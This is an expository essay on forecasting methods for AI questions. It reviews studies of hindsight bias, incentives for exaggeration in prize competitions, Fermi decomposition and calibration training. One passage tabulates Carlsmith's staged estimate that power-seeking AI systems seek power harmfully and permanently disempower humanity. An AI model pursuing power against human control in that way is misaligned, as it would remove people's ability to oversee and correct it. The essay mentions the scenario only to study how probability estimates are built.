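In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper), the psychologist Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects judgment. He gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, each with four possible outcomes, and asked how likely each outcome was based on the description. One described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who were not told how the war ended gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%. Others read the same passage with an added last sentence saying that the British had won, and they gave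 it 57.2%. Students who were told, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those not told the outcome.

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one students gave a higher probability to the outcome they believed to be true, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Their belief about the outcome also affected how they judged the evidence. Students told of a British victory considered it highly relevant that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those told of a Gurkha victory rated the same fact much less relevant. A host who chooses articles for a pastcasting packet also knows the outcome, and may unintentionally pick articles that point to it. The host could ask someone who doesn't know the outcome to choose them instead.

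In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, but they still overestimated how much they would have known. Fischhoff and Beyth likewise concluded that people generally can't tell how much knowing an outcome has changed their judgment.

Later evidence is less one-sided. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which participants who knew the outcome gave it an average probability of 59%. When the researchers then asked them to judge as if they didn't know it, the average fell to 49%, roughly undoing the bias. Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. One, with 890 participants, repeated his second experiment and found a medium-sized effect (0.60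 standard deviations on average), but the other two failed.

Pastcasters don't have to settle this dispute, because they write their forecast down before they learn the outcome. Suppose a player would have given a British victory 34%, as Fischhoff's uninformed students did. If he commits to that number, his log score for the victory is −1.08, and he can see how surprised he ought to be. If he reads about the victory first and decides that he would have said 57%, he gives himself −0.56, and about half the surprise disappears. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at the 1975 paper, describes the bias as underestimating how much one has to learn and says that, at worst, it could lead to "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

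Pastcasting also depends on people treating a past event with an unknown outcome as they would a future one. Fischhoff found some support for this in five further experiments, in which moving possible outcomes between past and future made no difference to how likely people thought they were. But these experiments used short descriptions of events, and they don't show that practice on past events improves forecasting.

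Hindsight bias can still return after a player sees the answer. One user suggested that Sage have forecasters study each resolved question and work out what the right probability would have been, but admitted that their answers might be biased. The results from Fischhoff's students are a reason to take that worry seriously. A player can learn more from a bad score by writing down his reasons with his forecast and checking them afterwards, instead of asking whether the outcome now seems obvious. It also helps to remember that events he puts at 34% should happen about a third of the time.

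### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

Relative log scoring rewards honesty when players care about their average score. Like any other proper scoring rule, it stops rewarding honesty when players care only about winning a prize for the highest total, because finishing last by a huge margin is then no worse than coming second.

In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), two forecasters compete on one question. One believes the probability is 80% and the other believes it is 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, so exaggerating raises her estimated chance of winning the prize from 20% to 80%.

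With more players, the best forecaster may have no chance of winning unless she exaggerates. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can't win even though her forecast is exactly right. If she said 0% or 100% instead, her chance of winning would rise from zero to 50%.

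Some competitors take their rivals' likely entries into account. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled his rivals' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. He had good reasons to do this, but predicting his rivals' submissions didn't improve his forecasts of the games.

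Adding more questions to a contest reduces the effect of luck, but less than one might expect. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments in which many contestants answered, for example, 100 questions. He found that the winner was less likely than intuition suggests to be one of the handful of best forecasters, because among so many contestants someone less accurate is likely to get lucky.

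Adding more questions doesn't guarantee honest forecasts either. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that clear leaders have an incentive to report less extreme probabilities than they believe. Suppose a forecaster knows that each of 32 independent events has a 90% chance, while her rivals say 50% for all of them. Under the Brier score, she wins with a forecast of 90% if more than 70% of the events happen, but with a forecast of 70% she wins if more than 60% do. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a sports team that slows the game down when it is ahead, while the team behind tries long shots.

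In that example she has little reason to misreport, because she would win more than 99.9% of the time by being honest. She has more reason when her lead is small. If each event has a 60% chance and her rivals still say 50%, she wins about 73% of the time by saying 60% and about 84% of the time by saying 55%. However, Monroe and colleagues prove that two forecasters will stay roughly honest if each thinks she might win and is unsure enough about what the other will report.

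### Contests that reward honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest which picks its winner by a fixed rule can make honesty strictly the best policy for everyone. Their solution is a lottery. In the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, each of n players starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, which then goes up or down depending on her score:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others)

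The score must lie between 0 and 1, so the competition uses one minus the Brier score. If the two forecasters from the earlier example honestly report their beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first has a 48.5% chance of winning the prize if the event happens and a 58.5% chance if it doesn't. Given her 80% belief, her overall chance is 50.5%. Exaggerating to 95% would lower it to 49.4%, so she does better by being honest.

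The drawback is that luck plays a very large part. In a group of n players, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so among 20 players even a perfect forecaster wins at most one time in ten. For contests with many unrelated questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the best forecaster almost certainly wins.

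The number of questions needed can be very large. With 100 players and a tolerance of 0.1, Frongillo and colleagues estimate that the original guarantee requires around a million questions. Even that tolerance is loose, since someone whose every probability was 30 percentage points off would count as close enough to a perfect forecaster. They show that the lotteries need fewer questions than this guarantee implied, and propose another method in which the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of players. This method uses machine-learning techniques to keep a small change in one forecast from having a large effect on who wins. Players may still gain by misreporting their forecasts slightly, but not by exaggerating them greatly.

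None of these lotteries fits Sage's scoring exactly. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a contest that rewards honesty cannot also reliably give better forecasters a better chance of winning if "better" is measured by the log score, because log scores have no lower limit. A pastcasting group that wanted a single-prize contest to reward honest forecasts would have to switch to the Brier score or a similar score.

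A simpler option for most groups is to give no prize for first place. A player's relative log score depends only on his own forecast, the old crowd forecast and the outcome, so he can track his average over several months even if his friends exaggerate their forecasts. If a group wants some competition, it can set a target that every player could reach, such as beating the crowd over the next hundred questions. But a player just short of the target near the end has a reason to gamble, so the group should keep recording his average afterwards.

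## Does breaking a quantity into parts improve the estimate?

People who recommend Fermi estimation claim that splitting a question into parts improves the answer to that question, and that practicing this makes someone a better forecaster. Psychologists have tested the first claim since the 1970s, with mixed results, but have hardly tested the second.

### How errors combine

The arithmetic is easiest in base-10 logarithms, where an error of a factor of ten counts as 1 and a factor of two counts as about 0.3. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the error of a product is the sum of the errors of its parts. If n parts have independent errors, each with a spread (standard deviation) of s, their product has a spread of s√n, by the same square-root rule that the player used for Gemini Ultra.

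Splitting a quantity into n parts, each estimated with a spread of s, beats a direct guess only if s√n is smaller than the spread of the direct guess. Suppose a forecaster's direct guesses have a spread of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall within a factor of ten of the truth. If she splits the question into three parts and estimates each with a spread of 0.3, the product has a spread of 0.3 × √3 ≈ 0.52, or a factor of about 3.3.

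According to *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates*, splitting a quantity into parts reduces the error only if people guess the parts better than they guess the whole, because variances add. Popular advice makes this sound easier than it is. *Fermi Estimates*, an online guide, says errors in the parts should "roughly cancel out, especially when there are many pieces". They partly cancel, but the total error still grows with every extra part. Eleven parts with a spread of 0.3 each give a product no better than the direct guess.

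Breaking a quantity into parts sometimes clearly improves the estimate. Before splitting the question, the lecturer in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Art of approximation* (2008) was 95% sure only that yearly oil imports lay between a million and a trillion barrels, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Multiplying six parts, each typically off by a factor of four, would have given a slightly smaller spread if their errors were independent. After splitting the question, he came within 10% of the true figure.

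If four equal parts have independent errors of 20%, their sum has an error of about 10%, while their product has an error of about 40%. Errors therefore cancel much more when a forecaster adds up the planned spending of several AI companies than when they multiply a chain of factors.

All this assumes that the errors are independent. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, give the example of two parts that are both 20% too high, which makes the product 44% too high. In the three-part example, suppose each estimate is also about 60% too high on average, or 0.2 in log10 units. The product is then 0.6 too high, a factor of four, and the typical error rises from a factor of 3.3 to about 6. On the log scale, a shared bias grows in proportion to n, not √n, so ten such parts would make the product 100 times too high. This matters for AI forecasting because someone who overestimates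 the pace of AI progress will probably overestimate the growth of spending, chip production and software efficiency.

### What the experiments found

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon gave 151 students three or five questions about quantities such as the number of American families. About half of each class answered directly. The others estimated parts that the researchers had chosen. For tobacco production, these included the share of people who smoked and the number of cigarettes in a pound of tobacco. The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so a perfect answer scored 1.

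Students who split the questions into parts did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in one. Splitting helped most on the questions they knew least about. For the number of families, the median estimate was off by a factor of about 1.3 with either method. For tobacco, 64% of direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of decomposed ones.

Some of the gain may have come from extra effort. One group, told that the task would take less than 15 minutes, was off by a median factor of 103 when estimating tobacco directly. Another group had to use the full 15 minutes. Its direct estimates were off by a factor of 9, which splitting reduced to 5.7. The researchers also changed the wording and order of the questions for that group, so the extra time may not explain the whole difference. Still, comparing a quick guess with a careful decomposition partly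 measures how long people thought.

The hardest question asked how many postcards Philadelphia students had sent in for a radio contest. The answer was 66.5 million, but the original paper gave it as 66.5 billion. MacGregor and Armstrong report that later papers repeated the misprint and nobody questioned it, which suggests that people have little feel for very large numbers.

MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval*, varied how much help people got with 16 questions, such as how many people American hospitals employ. One group received a complete set of parts and instructions for combining them, and another received only the parts. A third group listed and estimated its own factors, a fourth only listed them, and a fifth got no help. Accuracy and agreement between people generally improved with more structure, but in real life forecasters have to find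 the parts themselves.

MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed these data and found that nearly all the benefit came from questions about large, poorly known quantities. On six such questions, splitting reduced the error of the group's average estimate from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. On five questions with smaller answers on which people largely agreed, it raised the error from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3. Averaging removes most of the random differences between people, so the error of a factor of 99 must have come largely from a bias they shared. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to guess too low when a number is too big to picture. Splitting can remove that bias and reduce random error.

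They then tested the idea on 280 people who answered an advertisement in a student newspaper. The table shows the typical error factor (a geometric mean) for each question.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | Answer used | Direct estimate | Decomposed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
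| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide a year | 4.24 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

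Decomposition improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold improvement, but they got this figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Error factors are ratios, so it makes more sense to divide them, which gives a typical improvement of three- to fourfold.

Only the loss on Argentine immigrants was statistically significant, so the evidence that splitting hurts estimates of small quantities in general is limited. That question was already hard, with direct guesses off by a factor of five. The parts included the population of the United States, so people had to work down from hundreds of millions to a few thousand. Each part was also about as uncertain as the answer. The middle half of the direct guesses spanned a factor of 10, compared with about 140 for the decomposed ones.

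Knowing little about a quantity is a poor reason, by itself, to split it into parts. People rated their knowledge of Argentine immigration at 2.2 out of 10 and their knowledge of wheat production about the same, but splitting made the immigration estimates nearly ten times worse and the wheat estimates nearly seven times better.

Decomposition didn't make people much better calibrated either. Those who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. Those who split the questions into parts expected 33% to be that close, and 9% were. They were slightly less overconfident, but no more likely to get within 10%.

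*Divide and conquer* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) tested calibration more thoroughly. Participants gave five points of a probability distribution for each almanac quantity, either by estimating it directly or by giving five points for each of its parts and combining the results. Some used parts chosen by the researchers and others chose their own. Neither kind of decomposition significantly improved the accuracy of people's middle estimates or their calibration, but decomposition did reverse their bias. People tended to guess too low when they estimated directly and too high when they used parts. The truth often fell beyond a bound they were 99% sure of, above the upper bound for direct estimates and below the lower bound for estimates built from parts.

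These results are consistent with the large gains in other experiments if splitting a quantity replaces one bias with another. Splitting would then help a great deal when direct guesses are off by a factor of 100, and very little when it adds at least as much bias as it removes.

Later summaries are more favourable. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2014) describes three experiments, published by MacGregor in 2001, in which decomposition cut median errors by 36%, 50% and 67%. But all 31 questions involved high uncertainty, so the experiments don't show whether decomposition helps when uncertainty is lower. The paper also reports finding no study in which following any of its guidelines, including decomposition, reduced accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with the result for Argentine immigrants in Armstrong's own 1994 paper.

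They also describe a study closer to real forecasting, in which Jørgensen (2004) asked seven teams of experts to predict how long projects would take. The errors of forecasts built up from separate tasks were 49% smaller than those of direct forecasts. Seven teams is a small sample, and errors compound less when estimates are added than when they are multiplied, as in most Fermi estimates.

### When to split a question

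A forecaster can check whether splitting is worthwhile before relying on it by writing down a range for the whole quantity and one for each part, then combining the parts' ranges with the square-root rule. If her direct range is a factor of three either way and the combined range is a factor of six, she should keep the direct estimate. The number of operations in a large training run is a good candidate for splitting, because it has about 26 digits and nobody can picture it, but next year's price for a chatbot subscription isn't, because anyone who knows this year's price can make a decent guess.

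Looking up one of the parts also helps, since a known value adds no error. For the rest, forecasters should prefer parts they can estimate from experience. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* warns that "dogmatic" decomposition at the expense of simplicity may produce worse conclusions than unaided judgment.

Another option is to estimate the whole quantity in several ways and average the results. This lets the errors average out, whereas adding parts to a single chain adds their errors together. In *Estimation 101*, a chapter from the Berkeley forecasting course, Zhang and Ding estimate Iceland's population as 10 million by comparing it with Germany, 60,000 by comparing it with Alaska, and 200,000 by starting from the size of its capital. The geometric mean is about 490,000, which is within a factor of two of the true figure of around 300,000, although the first estimate was more than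 30 times too high.

### Multiplying probabilities

Many questions about AI are about the probability of an event rather than the size of a quantity. Forecasters often split the event into stages that must all happen, estimate the probability of each stage assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the probability that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

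| Stage | Probability, given the earlier stages | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI systems that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making them attractive but unsafe | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 5% |
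| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

The main objection to this method is that it invites what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster makes an event look unlikely by listing many stages. Almost any event can be made to look unlikely this way. Yudkowsky argues that people hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%, overlook routes that skip a stage, and fail to imagine how different the world would be if the earlier stages had happened. In his example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages in 2015 that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, or 2% overall, and Trump won. A candidate who gets through one stage is probably stronger than he looked, so his chance at the next should be higher. If Trump's chances had risen from 50% at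 the first stage to 70%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% at the others, the product would have been 20%.

Carlsmith's estimate is sensitive to this kind of shared error. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points increases the result from 5% to 12%, and lowering them by ten points reduces it to 2%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Defenders of the method can reply that the multiplication is correct as long as each probability takes the earlier stages into account. Direct guesses are also biased, in the opposite direction. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred this to a 50:50 bet, although the chance of seven reds is only 48%. People who judge a long chain of events as a whole may overestimate its probability, and multiplying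 the probabilities of the stages corrects that.

Forecasters can also break the opposite outcome into stages. Suppose someone thinks that humanity will avoid catastrophe only if developers notice the danger, agree to slow down, find a solution and all adopt it, and she gives each stage a 60% chance. Her estimate is then 13% for avoiding catastrophe and 87% for catastrophe. If she also accepts Carlsmith's numbers, she has given the same event probabilities of 5% and 87%, and has to work out which stages she misjudged or which aren't necessary.

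Breaking an event into the ways it could happen, rather than the stages it must pass through, tends to raise the estimate of its probability. Support theory (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains this by saying that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people put the chance that a random death was from natural causes at 58% on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. A forecaster who lists five ways AI could cause a disaster, and gives each a few per cent, may reach a total she would have rejected as too high if she had estimated it directly.

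*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* offers another explanation, that people tend to give every listed possibility the same probability. Someone who divides the future into four kinds of disaster and one good outcome then starts by giving disaster an 80% probability. But a longer list doesn't always raise the total. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that naming atypical examples of a category can make people think the whole category is less likely. A higher total may also be more accurate, if the list reminds a forecaster of a possibility she had forgotten.

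Some decompositions of probabilities don't bias the answer upward or downward. A forecaster who wants the probability that a law on AI will pass can estimate it separately for each possible winner of the next election, then average the estimates, weighted by each winner's chance of winning. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* describes two experiments with 32 general knowledge questions in which graduate business students gave more accurate and more consistent answers this way than when they estimated directly.

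Random error depends on the parts, and *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a formula for it. Suppose the election is 50:50 and the law has a 70% chance under one winner and 30% under the other. If the forecaster's three estimates have independent errors of ten percentage points, her combined forecast has an error of about eight points. If the chances are 90% and 10%, the error is nearly 11 points, because a mistake about the election matters more. A direct guess with an error of ten points would then be slightly better.

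This success doesn't show that multiplying a chain of stages works. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a forum post, cites a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which found that researchers had rarely compared decomposed forecasts with direct ones. The positive results in the review mostly came from splitting a series of figures into trend, seasonal pattern and special events, which has little in common with Carlsmith's stages. The post reports little later work and proposes an experiment in which four forecasters make 70 forecasts between them, spending 20 minutes on each and choosing at random whether to split the question. Each forecaster would need less than six hours, but 70 forecasts are only enough to detect a large difference between the two methods.

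### Does practice at splitting questions carry over?

The most direct test of training is *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, a 1989 report by Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic. They showed people a wrong value for an unfamiliar quantity and asked whether it was too high or too low. After four questions, participants took a tutorial on splitting a quantity into parts they knew or could estimate, then wrote out a decomposition for each of four more questions. Most learned to do it, but the share of correct decisions rose only from 65% to 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The gain was only marginally significant, and the researchers called it unimpressive. They also found that wrong facts in a decomposition could seriously bias the answer.

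An earlier experiment suggests that people learn little from following a decomposition that somebody else supplies. Lichtenstein and MacGregor (1984), in *Structuring as an Aid to Performance in Base-Rate Problems*, gave college students two problems in which they had to combine a base rate with other evidence, as a doctor does when a patient tests positive for a rare disease. Students who received a step-by-step procedure did better on the first problem. On the second, without help, they did no better than students who had never seen the procedure. Students who took a tutorial did best on both, though only 42% of their answers to the first problem and 31% to the second were within ten percentage points of the correct one. The tutorial results are evidence of transfer, but only to another problem of the same kind.

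This is a reason for Fermi players to build their own decompositions instead of reading model answers. Armstrong and colleagues found that 11 students who split two questions themselves were less accurate on both than 11 who received the parts, though the differences were not significant. But the study measured only the accuracy of those answers, and players might accept worse answers during practice if they learned more from them.

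Zhang and Ding call estimation "kind of like the weight room for forecasting", though they offer no experiment to support this. In one example of what a player might gain, the writer estimates the number of McDonald's restaurants in the United States by assuming four in Berkeley, a thousand Berkeleys in California and ten Californias in the country. This gives 40,000, but the true figure is about 14,000. Checking the parts, the writer finds that California has only about 400 times Berkeley's population, which would have given an estimate of 16,000.

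The player now knows something useful about California and may have learned to count people instead of imagining towns. None of these experiments tested whether such lessons help her forecast AI. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some volunteers to several months of Fermi practice and others to an equally demanding exercise, then compare both groups' forecasts on unresolved AI questions.

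## Does feedback on known answers improve calibration?

Psychologists have tested calibration feedback far more often than practice at Fermi estimation. In most of their experiments, people answer quiz questions, say how confident they are, and then get some feedback. Trivia-based calibration games and Fermi games that ask for ranges work in much the same way. Pastcasting is less similar because players do research first. None of the experiments below used questions about AI.

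The case for practising on quiz questions is partly statistical. Suppose a player is right about only 65% of the claims she makes at 80% confidence. After 50 such claims, the standard error of her hit rate is

√(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.067,

or 6.7 percentage points. The 15-point gap between her confidence and her hit rate is about 2.2 standard errors, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

A forecaster who spreads her answers evenly over six confidence levels from 50% to 100% needs 300 quiz questions to collect 50 answers at the 80% level. At a minute each, that takes five hours. Collecting as many answers from her AI forecasts would take ten years if 30 resolved each year. Smaller calibration errors take longer to find. If 75% of her 80% claims are true, she needs about 300 claims at that level before the gap reaches two standard errors.

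A forecaster can find out sooner whether she is overconfident overall by comparing her average confidence on all questions with the share she got right. This comparison misses errors that cancel out, such as being overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60%.

### Most of the gain comes at once

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 general knowledge questions, each with two possible answers. After each session, participants received a graph of their hit rate at each confidence level, along with several scores, and discussed them with a researcher for five to ten minutes. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement followed the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had the same result. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before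 the training.

This pattern makes more sense if participants mainly learned that they were too sure and adjusted their answers than if they built a skill through repetition.

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, so the students should have missed 2% of the time. They missed 41% of the time before feedback and 23% after one round, which was still more than ten times too often.

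Benson and Önkal's experiment in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (1992) is closer to forecasting, because participants predicted the results of football games. They made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Those who received feedback on their calibration improved, again in a single step, this time between the second and third sessions. Those who learned only the outcomes barely improved, and those who received feedback on discrimination did little better.

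A pastcaster on Sage's site sees the outcome and a score after each question, which is similar to the feedback that barely helped. Benson and Önkal's results are a reason for him to track how often his 80% forecasts come true.

### Knowing the subject and knowing how much one knows

A forecaster can improve her Brier score in two ways. On the 0 to 1 version, the average score splits into three parts:

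Brier score = variability + calibration error − discrimination

Variability is the share of events that happen multiplied by the share that don't, and the forecaster can't change it. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each probability she uses and how often events happen when she uses it. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall share of events that happen. Variability plus calibration error minus discrimination is 0.25 + 0 − 0.16 = 0.09 for Ben's forecasts of product launches and 0.25 + 0 − 0 = 0.25 for Anna's.

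Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, tested whether the same training improves both skills. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little art history and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. One group then received a graph of their calibration and a few minutes of individual advice. A second group heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and a third did an unrelated task. All three then judged 100 new slides, half of them hard and half easy. The table shows each group's averages before and after training.

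| Measure | Feedback on own record | Lecture on art history | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, hard slides | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Overconfidence, hard slides (percentage points) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides (percentage points) | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Discrimination, hard slides (higher is better) | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
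| Brier score, hard slides (lower is better) | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Students who got feedback on their own record became less overconfident but no better at telling the periods apart. The lecture taught students to recognise the periods, but on the easy slides their confidence rose more than their accuracy. Stone and Opel suspect that the lecturer made the rules for dating a work sound so definite that students expected to get nearly everything right.

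The lecture also improved the Brier score on hard slides more than the feedback did. On those slides, the students who received feedback on their record still scored slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time, because they knew too little about art for better calibration to help much.

Someone who reads a great deal about AI but never checks her forecasts may, like the students who heard the lecture, become both more accurate and more overconfident. Pastcasting could in principle improve both accuracy and calibration, since a player learns how long bills take to pass or how quickly benchmark scores rise while building up a record of her forecasts. But Stone and Opel's students learned about art from a lecturer, not by guessing and seeing the answer, so their results don't show that pastcasters would learn as much.

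The drop in the students' overconfidence is less impressive than it looks from the numbers, because they may have learned to be cautious without learning which answers called for caution. The researcher who advised them stressed avoiding extreme probabilities where appropriate. Afterwards they rarely said 0% or 100%, and most of their answers fell between 30% and 70%.

### Half an hour with an app

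Few people have a researcher to explain their calibration graph, but software may be able to help instead. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) tested this kind of training. The training took under 30 minutes and was not about football, but the study evaluated it with a college football forecasting tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts over 11 weeks. The more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores.

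Of the calibration feedback studies here, this one comes closest to what an AI forecaster needs, because it tested whether general training improved real forecasts about another subject. It also followed the students for most of a football season, rather than testing them only minutes after the training.

To estimate the effect, they used coarsened exact matching. Researchers using this method sort people into broad bands on characteristics that might affect the result, such as how closely students follow football and their marks in statistics. They then compare trained students only with untrained students in the same bands, and drop anyone who has no counterpart. Matching can't correct for differences that the researchers didn't measure, such as any difference in conscientiousness between the trained and untrained students.

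Even successful calibration training only slightly improves the Brier score. If a student's 80% claims are true 65% of the time, fully correcting that error improves her average score on those claims by 0.15², or about 0.02. A single student's 52 forecasts are also too few to show a modest gain, since the standard error of her hit rate is up to seven percentage points. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could look for a gain of that size because the students together made nearly 8,000 forecasts.

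The researchers call the study exploratory and say readers should treat the results only as a proof of concept, because the effect was modest and they still need to establish how the app produces it. The contrast between the more challenging training and the rest is another reason for caution, because comparing several versions of a training gives researchers more chances of finding one that seems to work.

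Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, ran much larger experiments and found no benefit. The Practical scoring rule is a version of the log score that Greenberg adapted to be easier for players to understand. In two experiments, 610 and 871 people chose which of two large cities had the higher population and said how confident they were. A control group received no feedback. A second group learned after each question whether they were right, and after each block of questions what percentage they had got right. A third group also saw their Practical score after each question and their overall over- or underconfidence after each block.

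Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a measure of willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, were better calibrated throughout but didn't improve more than others.

This is the most serious evidence against quiz games as calibration training, because the experiments were large and their setup closely resembled such a game. Participants didn't improve even at the task they were practising, which is a more basic failure than a lack of transfer. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide for decision makers, says that "calibration is trainable" and compares it to physical fitness. Martin and Mandel's results are a reason not to assume that every game with a running score provides that training.

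### Better calibrated or just less confident?

Overconfident people become better calibrated if they lower their confidence, even if they are no better at judging what they know. To find out whether their judgment has improved, researchers need to test people on questions they are underconfident about.

In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online calibration course by Hubbard Decision Research. The course takes three to four hours and includes six calibration tests, with feedback on each answer and on the analyst's overall record.

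It also teaches two techniques. In the equivalent bet test, the analyst imagines choosing between two bets that could each win her $1,000. She wins the first if her answer is right, and the second if she spins a wheel and it pays out, which has a chance equal to her stated confidence. If she prefers the wheel, she should lower her confidence, and if she prefers to bet on her answer, she should raise it. In a premortem, she assumes her answer is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and adjusts her answer.

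In Kelly and Mandel's own tests, the analysts judged 20 statements about city populations true or false, stated their confidence in each answer, and gave 90% ranges for 20 city populations. Before the course, their ranges were much too narrow, but they were underconfident about the statements. Afterwards, their ranges were much better calibrated, but they were even more underconfident about the statements.

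Averaged over both tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1. The final average was close to zero because ranges that were still too narrow offset true-or-false answers that were too cautious. The course would have looked very effective if Kelly and Mandel had tested only ranges, and harmful if they had tested only true-or-false statements.

They conclude that the course mainly made analysts less confident, and its content supports that interpretation. The course's tables show two degrees of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. It teaches people to start with extremely wide ranges, and in a premortem they consider only why an answer might be wrong.

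Kelly and Mandel also point out that analysts who improved more on one task didn't improve more on the other, although we would expect them to if the course had taught a general skill. This is weaker evidence because each task had only 20 questions before and after the course, so luck had a large effect on each analyst's measured improvement and could hide a real correlation. The study also had no control group, so some of the change may have come from taking a similar test twice.

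Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found a similar problem decades earlier. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), they retested 15 people three to twelve months after their training experiments. They also tested 12 untrained people and eight researchers, including themselves, who knew the literature on overconfidence. Everyone answered 500 questions, such as which of two cities was larger or which of two events happened first.

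To measure whether people adjusted to difficulty, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff split the questions into an easy and a hard half, and calculated

sensitivity = (confidence on easy questions − confidence on hard ones) ÷ (share correct on easy questions − share correct on hard ones)

A person whose confidence changes exactly as much as their accuracy scores 1. Someone equally confident on both halves scores 0.

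| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22% | 10% | 8% |
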